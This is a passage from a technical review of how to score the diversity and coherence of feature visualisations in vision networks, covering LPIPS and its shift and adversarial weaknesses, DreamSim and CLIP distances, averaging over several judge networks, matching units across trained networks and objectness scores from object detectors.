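Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgements using data from an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participant with a rule that picks the new image with the smallest LPIPS distance to any of the nine strongly activating ones. The later Machine Interpretability Score also automates this task.

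The rule's choices matched people's moderately well in the first two of the network's four main stages, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The match was weaker in the later stages. The team called LPIPS a "good first proxy" for human perception and restricted most of its further analysis to the first stage.

This supports the index only indirectly. The rule uses the closest of nine images, while the index averages over all pairs of five, so a unit can do well on one and badly on the other. If a unit responds to cats and cars, a new picture of a car will be close to one of the nine reference images, and the rule will pick it correctly. But the pairs that mix a cat with a car lower the index. The index was preferred because the rule's accuracy was often near its maximum, and so distinguished poorly between units, and because the rule takes longer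 to compute. The main results also come from a different network, for which there were no human data. It was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes.

#### Units against k-means directions

The team mainly used the index to test whether some directions in a layer are easier to interpret than its individual neurons. They ran k-means, which sorts images into a chosen number of groups by their pattern of activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction. In the first stage, 256 k-means directions had a higher index than the 256 neurons, whichever layer of LPIPS was used to measure distance. K-means also scored higher than several standard decomposition methods and a sparse autoencoder, with a mean index of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder. Changing the number of groups to 128 or 512 made little difference, and k-means helped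 both in the half of the neurons with high scores and in the half with low scores.

In the simulated choice task, the advantage was largest when the rule used colour and smallest when it used labels. The same gap between single units and k-means directions appeared in recordings from macaque visual cortex and in human brain scans. In the scans, early visual areas tended to gain more under colour similarity and later areas under label similarity, so the choice of similarity measure affects which units seem to benefit.

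Part of the k-means directions' advantage may come from the way they are compared. K-means groups images that produce similar activations, so the top images for a group's centre will have similar representations in the subject network. LPIPS may then also rate them as similar, because it relies on the features of another convolutional network. The gap also appeared in untrained networks, so a higher index alone doesn't show that a network has learned to use these directions, though they may still be useful.

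The team also summed pairs of neurons and compared the index of each sum with that of the higher-scoring neuron alone. Most sums scored lower, but a fair number scored higher, including some from pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. These higher scores fit the idea that networks spread features over several neurons.

#### The normalisation of the index

The index's absolute value depends on the divisor, which is printed as $M$ even though the double sum runs over all $M^2$ ordered pairs, including each image paired with itself. LPIPS is a distance, so the index uses its negative as the similarity, and each self-pair contributes zero. If five images have a mean pairwise LPIPS of 0.5, the 20 ordered pairs of different images add up to −10.

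| Division of the double sum | Five images | Ten images |
|---|---|---|
| By $M$, as printed | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| By $M^2$, all ordered pairs | −0.4 | −0.45 |
| By $M(M-1)$, self-pairs dropped | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three rows rank the units within one study identically, because each row only rescales the sum. Values from studies with different numbers of images are comparable only in the last row, where the index is $-D$. The published values don't show which version the team computed. An index of −0.0159 implies a mean LPIPS of 0.004, 0.020 or 0.016, depending on the version. All three are far below the distances typical of image generation, perhaps because the team computed the index from single layers of LPIPS. The paper reports the index in arbitrary units.

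Whether a high $D$ counts for or against a unit matters more than how $D$ is scaled. Treating average similarity as a measure of coherence penalises every multifaceted unit. For example, a set of dog faces seen from many angles has a high $D$ and therefore a low interpretability index, although it is easy to see that all the images show dog faces.

### Small shifts

Ordinary restarts often produce the same pattern in slightly different places, and LPIPS is more sensitive to such shifts than people are. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) first tested how readily people notice shifts. Thirty participants, warned that there might be a shift, compared pairs of photographic crops side by side. They called the crops the same in 93 per cent of trials with no shift, 81 per cent with a one-pixel shift and 56 per cent with a two-pixel shift.

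They then took the triplets behind LPIPS, shifted the two distorted patches by one to three pixels but not the original, and counted how often this reversed which patch a distance ranked closer to the original. On patches of 256 by 256 pixels, LPIPS with AlexNet had 2.8 per cent of its rankings reversed by a one-pixel shift and 3.8 per cent by a three-pixel shift. For pixel distance, the rates were 3.6 and 10.8 per cent. On patches of 64 by 64, where one pixel is a larger part of the picture, a one-pixel shift reversed 6.8 per cent of LPIPS rankings. Adding smoothing filters inside the LPIPS network lowered the one-pixel rate on the large patches to 0.7 per cent and left agreement with human judgements nearly the same.

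These rates may overstate how robust LPIPS is, because a ranking can stay the same even when both distances have grown. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested whether a distance is smaller for pairs of images that people can't tell apart than for pairs that they can, which is closer to what a diversity score needs. After a shift of two pixels, LPIPS with learned weights lost about 3 points on this test and LPIPS without them about 7, while both lost only a fraction of a point on the ranking test. A set of near-duplicates in slightly different positions may therefore get a higher $D$ than it should.

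Sensitivity to position is useful for some units. A distance that ignored position would give the six images for Cadena and colleagues' model complex cell a diversity near zero, hiding the cell's tolerance to position. A researcher can separate differences in position from other differences by computing $D$ twice, once on the original images and once after shifting each pair into the best alignment.

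### Adversarial changes and E-LPIPS

LPIPS also has faults that an optimiser can exploit. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) demonstrated this with two attacks on 30 photographs. The first searched for an image as close as possible to a completely different photograph, while keeping its LPIPS distance to the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images looked nothing like the originals, and when LPIPS used the VGG network, they were about 16 times as far from the originals in pixel terms as the noisy copies were. The second attack maximised LPIPS while allowing only a faint change to the pixels. The altered photographs looked almost the same as before, yet their average LPIPS distance to the originals was 3.1 times the average between two different photographs in the dataset.

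Their remedy, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over many random transformations $T$ of the images:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\, d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x), T(y)) \,\big].$$

Each transformation combines a shift of up to seven pixels, flips, a swap of the horizontal and vertical axes, a reordering of the colour channels, a change of brightness and a reduction in size. E-LPIPS also compares all convolutional layers and the input pixels, switches off 1 per cent of the activations at random, and replaces the network's max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small area, with averaging. The recommended minimum for a precise value is 300 transformations. Under the two attacks, the figures fell from about 16 to 3.0 and from 3.1 to 0.63. Agreement with people was about the same, at 69.2 per cent for E-LPIPS and 68.7 per cent for ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

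E-LPIPS doesn't remove the sensitivity to shifts. In Ghildyal and Liu's test on large patches, 5.8 per cent of its rankings reversed after a one-pixel shift, twice as many as for ordinary LPIPS. One reason may be that E-LPIPS applies the same transformation to both images, which doesn't remove an offset between them. The reversal rate was also almost identical for shifts of one, two and three pixels, which suggests that many of the reversals came from the randomness in E-LPIPS rather than from the shift.

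How much the attacks matter for feature visualisations depends on what the optimiser maximises. In plain activation maximisation, it maximises only activation in the subject network, so it would exploit a fault in LPIPS only by accident. This is more likely if the subject and judge networks are similar. If LPIPS itself is the diversity term, the optimiser is carrying out the second attack, and the easiest way to raise the score may be to change the images in ways people can't see.

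### Layers, meaning and unfamiliar images

"LPIPS" can refer to several distances. It can be computed with AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, using learned or equal weights, and some studies use single layers. Klindt and colleagues found that the index tended to rise with the depth of the LPIPS layer, for both neurons and k-means directions, so values from different layers aren't comparable.

A newer or more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily measure perceptual distance better. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a network's classification performance and its agreement with people's similarity judgements, but only across variants of AlexNet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which the correlation can be negative.

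Training a distance on patches of 64 by 64 pixels can make it sensitive to blur and noise, but not to whether two pictures show the same kind of animal. For a unit in a late layer, LPIPS may place two cats in different poses almost as far apart as a cat and a car. This probably explains part of the weaker agreement with people in the later stages of ResNet-50.

Feature visualisations also have odd colours, repeated motifs and patterns that fill the frame, so they look unlike the distorted photographs on which people made their choices. Fitting a network to those choices can transfer poorly to other kinds of images. When Zhang and colleagues let all of AlexNet adapt to the human choices, and not only the channel weights, agreement rose from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent on the distortions but fell from 65.0 to 64.3 per cent on the outputs of real image-processing programs. The standard weights are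 safer because they change the network so little, and they slightly improved agreement on both tests. But even the real programs worked on photographs, so neither test provides much evidence about images synthesised for a unit.

### Distances from CLIP, DINO and DreamSim

The main alternatives reduce each image to a single vector. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and DINO is one trained on images without labels. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) gives the usual formula for both. If $f(x)$ is the network's vector for image $x$, the similarity of two images is the cosine

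$$s(x, y) = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(y)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(y) \rVert},$$

and $1 - s$ serves as a distance. The details vary here too. *One Model for All* (2025) takes 512 numbers per image from one version of CLIP, while for DINO it averages the vectors of all the small patches into which DINOv2 divides the image, giving 768 numbers. Such an average discards where things are, as the Gram matrix does.

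DreamSim starts from the same networks and adds human judgements. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that existing perceptual distances capture colour and texture but miss layout, pose and content. They used text-to-image models to make triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations that differ in things like pose, viewpoint, the colour of the main object or the number of items. They then asked people which variation was more similar to the reference. The dataset has 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024). According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim joins the vectors from CLIP, DINO and OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and is then fine-tuned to match people's choices. An MIT thesis on the metric, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, reports that it responds mainly to foreground objects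 and what they are, but also to colour and layout.

| Distance | Features compared | Position | Human choices used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Several layers of one classifier | Compared point by point | Channel weights only, on distorted patches |
| CLIP | One vector per image | No point-by-point comparison | None |
| DINO | One vector per image, sometimes a mean over patches | No point-by-point comparison | None |
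| DreamSim | Joined vectors from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO | No point-by-point comparison | Fine-tuned on about 20,000 triplets |

DreamSim seems better for late units, whose images contain objects, and LPIPS for early units, where a small change in an edge or a curve can matter. But changing the distance doesn't solve the problem of clumps, because for vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $s$, $1 - s$ is half the squared distance between them.

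### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) compared LPIPS and DreamSim with general multimodal models, which take images and text together. One task was to find the odd one out in a set of images. The others were to judge which of two images was closer to a reference, using the outputs of several kinds of image software. The scores are percentage agreement with people's judgements.

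| Task | LPIPS | DreamSim | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 46.2 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Two choices, composite images | 69.4 | 67.0 | 78.6 | 74.6 |
| Two choices, image-to-3D outputs | 65.9 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 74.4 |
| Two choices, all outputs | 69.5 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 76.1 |

DreamSim beats LPIPS by a modest margin of about 3 points across all outputs, but does not beat it on composites. Both do worst on the odd-one-out task, partly because similarity is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues had already asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and a distance that gives each pair of images one fixed number can't adapt to the kind of similarity intended. A researcher can tell a multimodal model which kind to judge, which might suit feature visualisations, where shape may matter for one unit and texture for another.

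Textures resemble the images of early units more closely. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether LPIPS, DreamSim and a third metric, DISTS, give a smaller distance between two crops of the same real texture than between a real crop and a synthetic imitation. With 10,000 pairs for each comparison, DreamSim did this most consistently. This favours DreamSim for deciding whether several images show the same texture, even though it was trained mainly on pictures of objects. The result doesn't show that DreamSim would detect a change in the position of a pattern, since a metric scores better on this test by ignoring such changes.

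Two metrics can also agree on averages but differ on individual pairs. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating the next page of an illustrated story, reports a correlation of −0.98 between DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity. The correlation is across the averages of 32 system configurations, which together produced about 28,000 images. A unit's set of ten images has only 45 pairs, all of similar pictures, so the two metrics could easily rank units differently. Averaging the scores from several judge networks is one way to handle such differences.

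Metrics fine-tuned on human choices are still vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that ordinary DINO and DreamSim scored close to zero when an attacker altered the images, while versions built on adversarially trained networks kept part of their performance. As with LPIPS, neither DINO nor DreamSim is safe as a diversity term unless someone checks the resulting images. *CLPIPS* (2026) tries to bring LPIPS closer to human judgement by tuning it on human rankings from the task at hand. A researcher with a few hundred rankings of feature visualisations could do the same, which would at least fit the weights to the right kind of image.

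Even close agreement on pairs may not be enough to measure the diversity of a set. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took real photographs as queries, found the nearest image to each in a reference set of other real photographs, and counted how many different images came up. With as many queries as reference images, about 63 per cent of the set should come up if every reference image is equally likely to be the nearest. Every feature extractor they tested fell short of this. They conclude that the extractors place different photographs too close together and so understate real diversity. Some of the shortfall may instead come from the photographs themselves, which may not be evenly spread.

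They correct for this by dividing the score of the generated images by the score that real images get from the same extractor. The equivalent for a unit is the $D$ of its feature visualisations divided by the $D$ of an equal number of its natural exemplars. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the optimiser has missed some of what activates the unit, while a ratio well above 1 suggests that artefacts account for part of the variety.

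## Similarity measured with several networks

LPIPS, CLIP and DreamSim can rank the same units differently, and it isn't clear which of them suits feature visualisations best. One response is to use several networks at once, which can mean three different things:

- computing the distance between the same two images with several judge networks and combining the results;
- showing one subject network's visualisations to other classifiers, to see whether they recognise the intended class;
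- training several subject networks and comparing the visualisations of corresponding units.

Of these methods, only combining several judge networks measures how alike the images in one unit's set are. Checking whether other classifiers recognise the images tests each image separately, and comparing subject networks tests whether the same feature would appear again if someone retrained the network.

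### Combining judge networks

If $f_k(x)$ is the vector that judge $k$ produces for image $x$, the mean cosine similarity over $K$ judges is

$$\bar{s}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f_k(x) \cdot f_k(y)}{\lVert f_k(x) \rVert \, \lVert f_k(y) \rVert},$$

and $1 - \bar{s}$ can serve as the distance in the diversity score $D$. The judges' vectors can differ in length, because each cosine compares two vectors from the same judge.

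Joining the judges' vectors, as DreamSim does, is closely related to averaging. If each judge's vector is scaled to length 1 before all $K$ are joined, the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the $K$ cosines. Each joined vector has a squared length of $K$, so their cosine is exactly the mean, $\bar{s}$. Without the scaling, the judges with the longest vectors get the most weight. DreamSim is more than an average because it is fine-tuned on human choices. E-LPIPS, by Kettunen and colleagues, uses a single judge network and averages over an ensemble of random transformations of the images. This can't correct an error that the network makes under every transformation.

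Averaging distances from different networks makes sense only if the distances are on the same scale. Suppose the mean distances for units 1 and 2 are 0.2 and 0.6 when measured with network A, and 50 and 40 when measured with network B. The averages are 25.1 and 20.3, so unit 1 ranks above unit 2, as it does with network B alone, because B's distances are so much larger.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
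| Judge A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 50 | 40 |
| Raw average | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| Average after dividing each judge's distances by their mean | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Average after standardising each judge's distances | 0 | 0 |

The raw average ranks the two units as judge B does, and would do so even if judge A's two distances were swapped. Dividing each judge's distances by their mean reverses the order, because A's distances differ by a factor of three and B's by only a quarter. Standardising each judge's distances, by subtracting their mean over all units and dividing by their standard deviation, gives every judge the same spread. The two units then tie, which seems the fairest summary when two judges rank them in opposite orders.

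Cosines should be standardised too, even though they always lie between −1 and 1. If one judge places nearly all visualisations between 0.8 and 0.9 and another spreads them from 0.1 to 0.9, the second judge will largely determine the average. Standardised scores depend on which units are in the study, since adding a few hundred noise units would shift every other unit's score. To compare results between studies, researchers could instead take each judge's mean and standard deviation from a fixed set of reference images.

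Averaging similarity scores from several networks hides any differences between them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* keeps DINO and CLIP similarities as separate scores when evaluating edited photographs, which is often the better choice for feature visualisations too. If the two scores for a unit differ, its images may, for example, vary in layout but not in content. An average would place the unit in the middle of the scale without showing why.

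### Errors that judges share

Averaging helps most when the judges make different mistakes. Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis*, give the standard formula for the average squared error of an ensemble of $K$ equally weighted networks:

$$\text{error} = \overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\,\overline{\text{cov}}.$$

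The formula was developed for networks that make predictions, but it applies equally to judges that estimate a distance, if there is a true value to compare their estimates with, such as the average rating from a large group of people. The bias is how much too high or too low the judges' estimates are on average. The variance is how much one judge's errors vary from pair to pair, and the covariance is how much two judges' errors rise and fall together.

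Adding networks shrinks only the variance term. If ten networks have no bias, an error variance of 1 and an error covariance of 0.5 between any two, their average has an error variance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With uncorrelated errors it would be 0.1. The average of the ten is therefore less accurate than the average of two networks with uncorrelated errors. A hundred networks would still leave an error variance of 0.505, and if all of them overestimate the distance between images with odd colours, adding more will not remove that bias.

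Networks trained on the same photographs are likely to share errors in this way. The AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS are not three independent measures, because all three networks learned from ImageNet and Zhang and colleagues fitted their channel weights to the same human choices. Averaging DreamSim with CLIP and DINO has a more obvious problem, since DreamSim already contains both. Networks with different training data can also share a weakness of design. *DiffSim* argues that CLIP and DINO, which both compress an image into a single vector, emphasise the image's category over the details of its appearance. If so, both could miss the same difference in texture between two visualisations.

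*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained networks using a universality score, which measures how much each dimension of one network's representation recurs in the others. The trained networks averaged 0.196, while a representation built from the image pixels alone scored 0.031, close to the level of random noise. The networks therefore share something learned that isn't simply present in the input. Their agreement can't show whether this shared part matches human perception or is a common mistake, so it is weaker evidence than the number of networks suggests.

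Choosing judges with different architectures may reduce the overlap. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) compared attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps varied more among independently trained networks of different architectures than among networks of one architecture that had been trained to make different predictions. However, the published comparison shows only eight images, and two networks can rely on different parts of an image and still make the same error. A more direct approach is to measure the judges' errors on pairs of images that people have rated, and choose the judges whose errors are least correlated.

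### Showing the images to other classifiers

Fel and colleagues call their test with six outside classifiers a transferability score. It checks whether an image made for a class contains visible evidence of that class or only exploits a quirk of the subject network. They ran it on images from three subject networks. The table gives the percentage that each outside classifier assigned to the intended class, for images made with MACO and with the 2017 recipe, which the paper calls the Fourier method.

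| Outside classifier | FlexiViT images (MACO / Fourier) | ViT images (MACO / Fourier) | ResNetV2 images (MACO / Fourier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNext | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

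MACO scores higher in all 18 comparisons. Its smallest lead is 11 points, with MobileNet and Xception on the ViT images, which is too large to be due to chance with 500 images. The old recipe's lowest figure, 20 per cent, is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so its images do contain some recognisable evidence, even for the newer networks on which Fel and colleagues consider it a failure.

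The Fourier figures change little from one subject network to another. Xception recognises between 61 and 64 per cent of these images, and EfficientNet between 21 and 25. For this method, the score seems to depend mainly on how well the outside classifier handles unnatural images. MACO's average over the six classifiers varies much more, at 64 per cent for ViT, 81 for FlexiViT and 91 for ResNetV2.

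Part of MACO's lead may have little to do with the units. Because MACO uses the frequency strengths of natural images, its pictures resemble the outside classifiers' training data more closely than the Fourier images do. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with a learned image generator to keep the comparison fair, but MACO's average frequency strengths, which come from real photographs, are also prior knowledge. One control would be to combine the phases from the Fourier images with the natural strengths and repeat the test. If accuracy rose sharply, the removal of unnatural frequencies would explain much of the lead.

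Transfer is also imperfect evidence of faithfulness. If most training photographs of a certain fish show an angler's hands, a visualisation full of hands might transfer very well, because every classifier trained on those photographs could have learned to rely on the hands. An image that accurately shows a feature peculiar to the subject network should transfer badly. Fel and colleagues similarly say of all their scores that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score lower.

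The test works only for output classes, as the paper states. EfficientNet has an output for "bell pepper", so a researcher knows which output to check when testing a visualisation of another network's bell pepper unit. A hidden channel has no label, so the researcher doesn't know which EfficientNet channel, if any, has the same function.

### Matching units across networks

Hidden units in two separately trained networks need to be matched even when the architecture is identical, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping unit 17 with unit 40, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. Training starts from random weights, so a curve detector that is unit 17 in one network may be unit 40 in another, or missing altogether.

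Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, matched units by how they respond to real images. They trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, with different random starting weights, and recorded every unit's activations on the validation photographs. For unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

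where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations, $\mu$ their means and $\sigma$ their standard deviations. Correlation ignores the overall strength of the responses, so a unit can match another that does the same thing at twice the scale.

They then paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit of the first network its most correlated partner in the second, so two units may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit once and maximises the total correlation. Suppose units A1 and A2 in the first network both detect faces, and B1 is the only face detector in the second. A1 and A2 correlate with B1 at 0.9 and 0.8, but with another unit, B2, at only 0.2 and 0.3. Semi-matching pairs both with B1, while one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Someone comparing the visualisations of A2 and B2 would then conclude that the second network has no unit similar to A2, although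 B1 also detects faces.

In the first layer, the best semi-matched pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn some features reliably and others only occasionally. The average match was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

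In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about VGG and ResNet networks. They compared a layer from each of two networks, testing whether each unit's activations could be reproduced, within a set error, by a weighted sum of activations from the other layer. Their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers, removes those that fail, and retests the rest until none fail. Few units remained in most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. More units sometimes remained in layers near the input and output, which the paper attributes to the networks sharing images and labels, but even there almost no unit matched a single unit in the other network.

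The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a strict threshold can reject a good match. If two units' activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the best scaled copy of one still differs from the other by $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or 44 per cent, of the other's norm. The results also come from different networks, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their criterion is the right one.

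Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem, though the available figures come from outside vision. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network have directions in the same space, so their cosine similarity can be measured directly. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features five times and counted two features as matched if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93 per cent of the features had a match, compared with about 30 per cent in earlier work on large autoencoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matched directions fell from 92 per cent with 512 features to 55 per cent with 32,768. If vision autoencoders behave similarly, a visualisation from a large one may show a direction that retraining would not reproduce.

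After matching, a researcher can visualise both units in each pair and measure the distance between the visualisations. The matching should use activations on real images, as Li and colleagues did, because pairing units by how alike their visualisations look would guarantee high agreement.

### Networks with a common parent

Whitaker and Whitley avoided the matching problem by comparing networks derived from one parent, an Inception network already trained on ImageNet. They produced two pairs of child networks. For the first pair, called a Snapshot Ensemble, they continued training the parent for two cycles of 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved the network after each cycle. For the second, called a Prune and Tune Ensemble, they removed a random half of the parent's weights to make one child and the opposite half to make the other, then trained each for 40 epochs. Since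 both children in a pair inherit their channels from the parent, channel 17 in one has at least the same origin as channel 17 in the other.

They made one visualisation per child for each of the 1,024 channels in the last convolutional layer and compared the siblings' images using image hashes. The simplest of these, the average hash, shrinks an image to 8 by 8 grey pixels and records each pixel as 1 if it is brighter than the mean and 0 otherwise. The distance between two images is the number of these 64 bits that differ.

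| Hash | Snapshot siblings | Prune and Tune siblings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.85 | 31.16 | 0.31 |
| Perceptual | 30.77 | 31.19 | 0.42 |
| Difference | 31.55 | 31.60 | 0.05 |
| Wavelet | 30.94 | 31.17 | 0.23 |

Whitaker and Whitley conclude that the Prune and Tune children have significantly more diverse features. The differences are all in that direction, but they are small, and the paper gives a margin of 0.25 to 0.28 on each mean. The four hashes are also computed from the same images, so they are far from independent tests. Whitaker's dissertation, *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023), presents the hash comparison again with the same conclusion.

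A larger problem is that every mean is close to 32, the distance expected between two random 64-bit strings. The hash probably fails to detect similarities between the channels in sibling networks, since Whitaker and Whitley describe the snapshot images as closely resembling the parent's. Their objective sums a channel's activation over all positions, so the optimiser can put a pattern anywhere in the frame, but an 8-by-8 hash records little except where the light and dark areas fall. Images from two restarts for the same channel of the same network might be almost as far apart.

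That comparison would show how to read the result. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the mean distance between restarts for one unit, $D_{\text{match}}$ the distance between matched units in two networks, and $D_{\text{other}}$ the distance between unrelated units. A simple measure of agreement is then

$$A = \frac{D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{match}}}{D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{same}}}.$$

The similarity score equals 1 when matched units' images are as alike as images from different restarts of one unit, and 0 when they are no more alike than images for unrelated units. If the two baselines in the denominator are almost equal, the distance can't detect agreement, and the researcher should replace it. LPIPS after alignment or a DreamSim distance would be a better candidate than a hash.

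These two works by Whitaker appear to be the only ones that use an ensemble to score visualisations of hidden units. Their ensemble consists of subject networks, and no published study seems to score such images with several judge networks.

### Agreement before training

Even strong agreement between networks need not come from training, as Cohen and Gilmore (2026) show in *ConwayNet*. After each layer, they add a fixed rule, modelled on the Game of Life, that strengthens or weakens each unit according to the input around its position. They tested it in a ten-layer network for handwritten digits, in which every hidden layer has one unit per pixel of the image. Units with the same number therefore have the same image position in every network, so they could be compared without first being matched.

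They trained the network several times from different random weights and correlated the activations of same-numbered units in layers 6 to 10 over real test images. Then they repeated the measurement on the untrained versions of the same networks.

| Rule added to each layer | Agreement after training | Agreement before training |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B5/S3, the paper's main rule | 0.83 | 0.11 |
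| Day & Night, another Game of Life variant | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Moderate blur of the layer's input (weight 0.75) | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Strong blur of the layer's input (weight 0.95) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

After training, Day & Night and the strong blur show the highest agreement, but nearly all of it existed before training. With the strong blur, each layer is largely a blurred copy of its input, so two networks agree whatever their weights. B5/S3 has lower final agreement, but most of it is learned. A researcher who compared only trained networks would therefore wrongly rank B5/S3 below the other two as evidence of shared learning. The source of the agreement also varies with depth in the B5/S3 network, where much of the coarse agreement in the first five layers exists before training.

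Despite the plain network's score of zero, its separate trainings learned similar information. Cohen and Gilmore also compared whole layers with CKA, a measure of similarity that ignores how a layer divides information among its units, and got values between 0.89 and 0.97. Each trained network distributes the information over its units differently, so comparing same-numbered units misses the similarity entirely, and one-to-one matching may recover only part of it.

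Cohen and Gilmore measured activations on real digits, so their numbers don't apply to feature visualisations, but their control does. Visualisations may agree across networks because the architecture makes certain patterns more likely, because the penalty makes every image equally smooth, or because the researcher started both searches from the same noise. Making visualisations for untrained networks with identical settings would show how much agreement these causes produce without training. The untrained networks' units must also be matched in the same way, since picking the most correlated of hundreds of units will find some resemblance even where training has created none.

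## Objectness scores from object detectors

The coherence score $C$ must be based on ratings of individual images, because distances between images don't show whether any one of them contains something recognisable. Ten near-identical patches of static can be as close to each other as ten pictures of the same dog. An obvious candidate for rating single images is an object detector, a network that finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. If it finds something with high confidence in every image made for a unit, the images may well show objects.

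Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea. Researchers have run detectors on images optimised for those detectors, but apparently not to score visualisations of another network's hidden units. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, and the evidence about it comes from related work.

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used a fairly similar method in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, but with units from AlexNet, an image classifier, instead of an object detector. In over 250 experiments, they optimised images to excite sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys. They then measured how strongly the images activated groups of AlexNet units selected for responding to faces, body parts, buildings and so on, with 200 random units for comparison. Images made for early visual areas showed more black-and-white contours, and images made for a late area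 showed more animal features. This method can show which features an image contains, but not whether they form an object in one place.

### What a detector returns

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, describe the output of a modern detector as a list of objects. Each object has a category from a fixed set, a box given by its position, height and width, and a confidence. Some models also output a mask of the object's exact pixels.

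The network first produces far more boxes than it returns. *YOLO – You only look 10647 times* (2022) is named after the number of candidate boxes that one version of the YOLO detector produces per image. Each candidate has a position, a size, a confidence value and a probability for every class. The software then discards candidates below a confidence threshold. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident, a step called non-maximum suppression.

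Some papers use "object detector" to mean a single unit. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) counts 858 "object detectors" in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, meaning units whose activity matches a labelled object in real photographs. Here, the term always means a separate network that scores the visualisations.

### Objectness and class confidence

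Detectors can supply several different scores. The oldest is objectness in the sense of Alexe, Deselaers and Ferrari, who asked in 2010 how likely a window in an image is to contain an object of any class. They measured a few simple cues, such as how much the window's colours differ from its surroundings and whether regions of uniform colour cross its border. With $c_k$ as the value of cue $k$ in window $w$, they combined the cues as if they were independent:

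$$P(\text{obj} \mid w) = \frac{P(\text{obj}) \prod_k P(c_k \mid \text{obj})}{P(\text{obj}) \prod_k P(c_k \mid \text{obj}) + P(\text{bg}) \prod_k P(c_k \mid \text{bg})},$$

where "bg" stands for background. If objects and background are equally common, and each of two cues has a value three times as likely in object windows, the objectness is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This score needs no list of classes. It would presumably also be high for a plain disc on a plain background, which may suit the images of some units.

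Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, learns objectness instead. One part of it, the region proposal network, gives each candidate box $i$ the score

$$o_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}},$$

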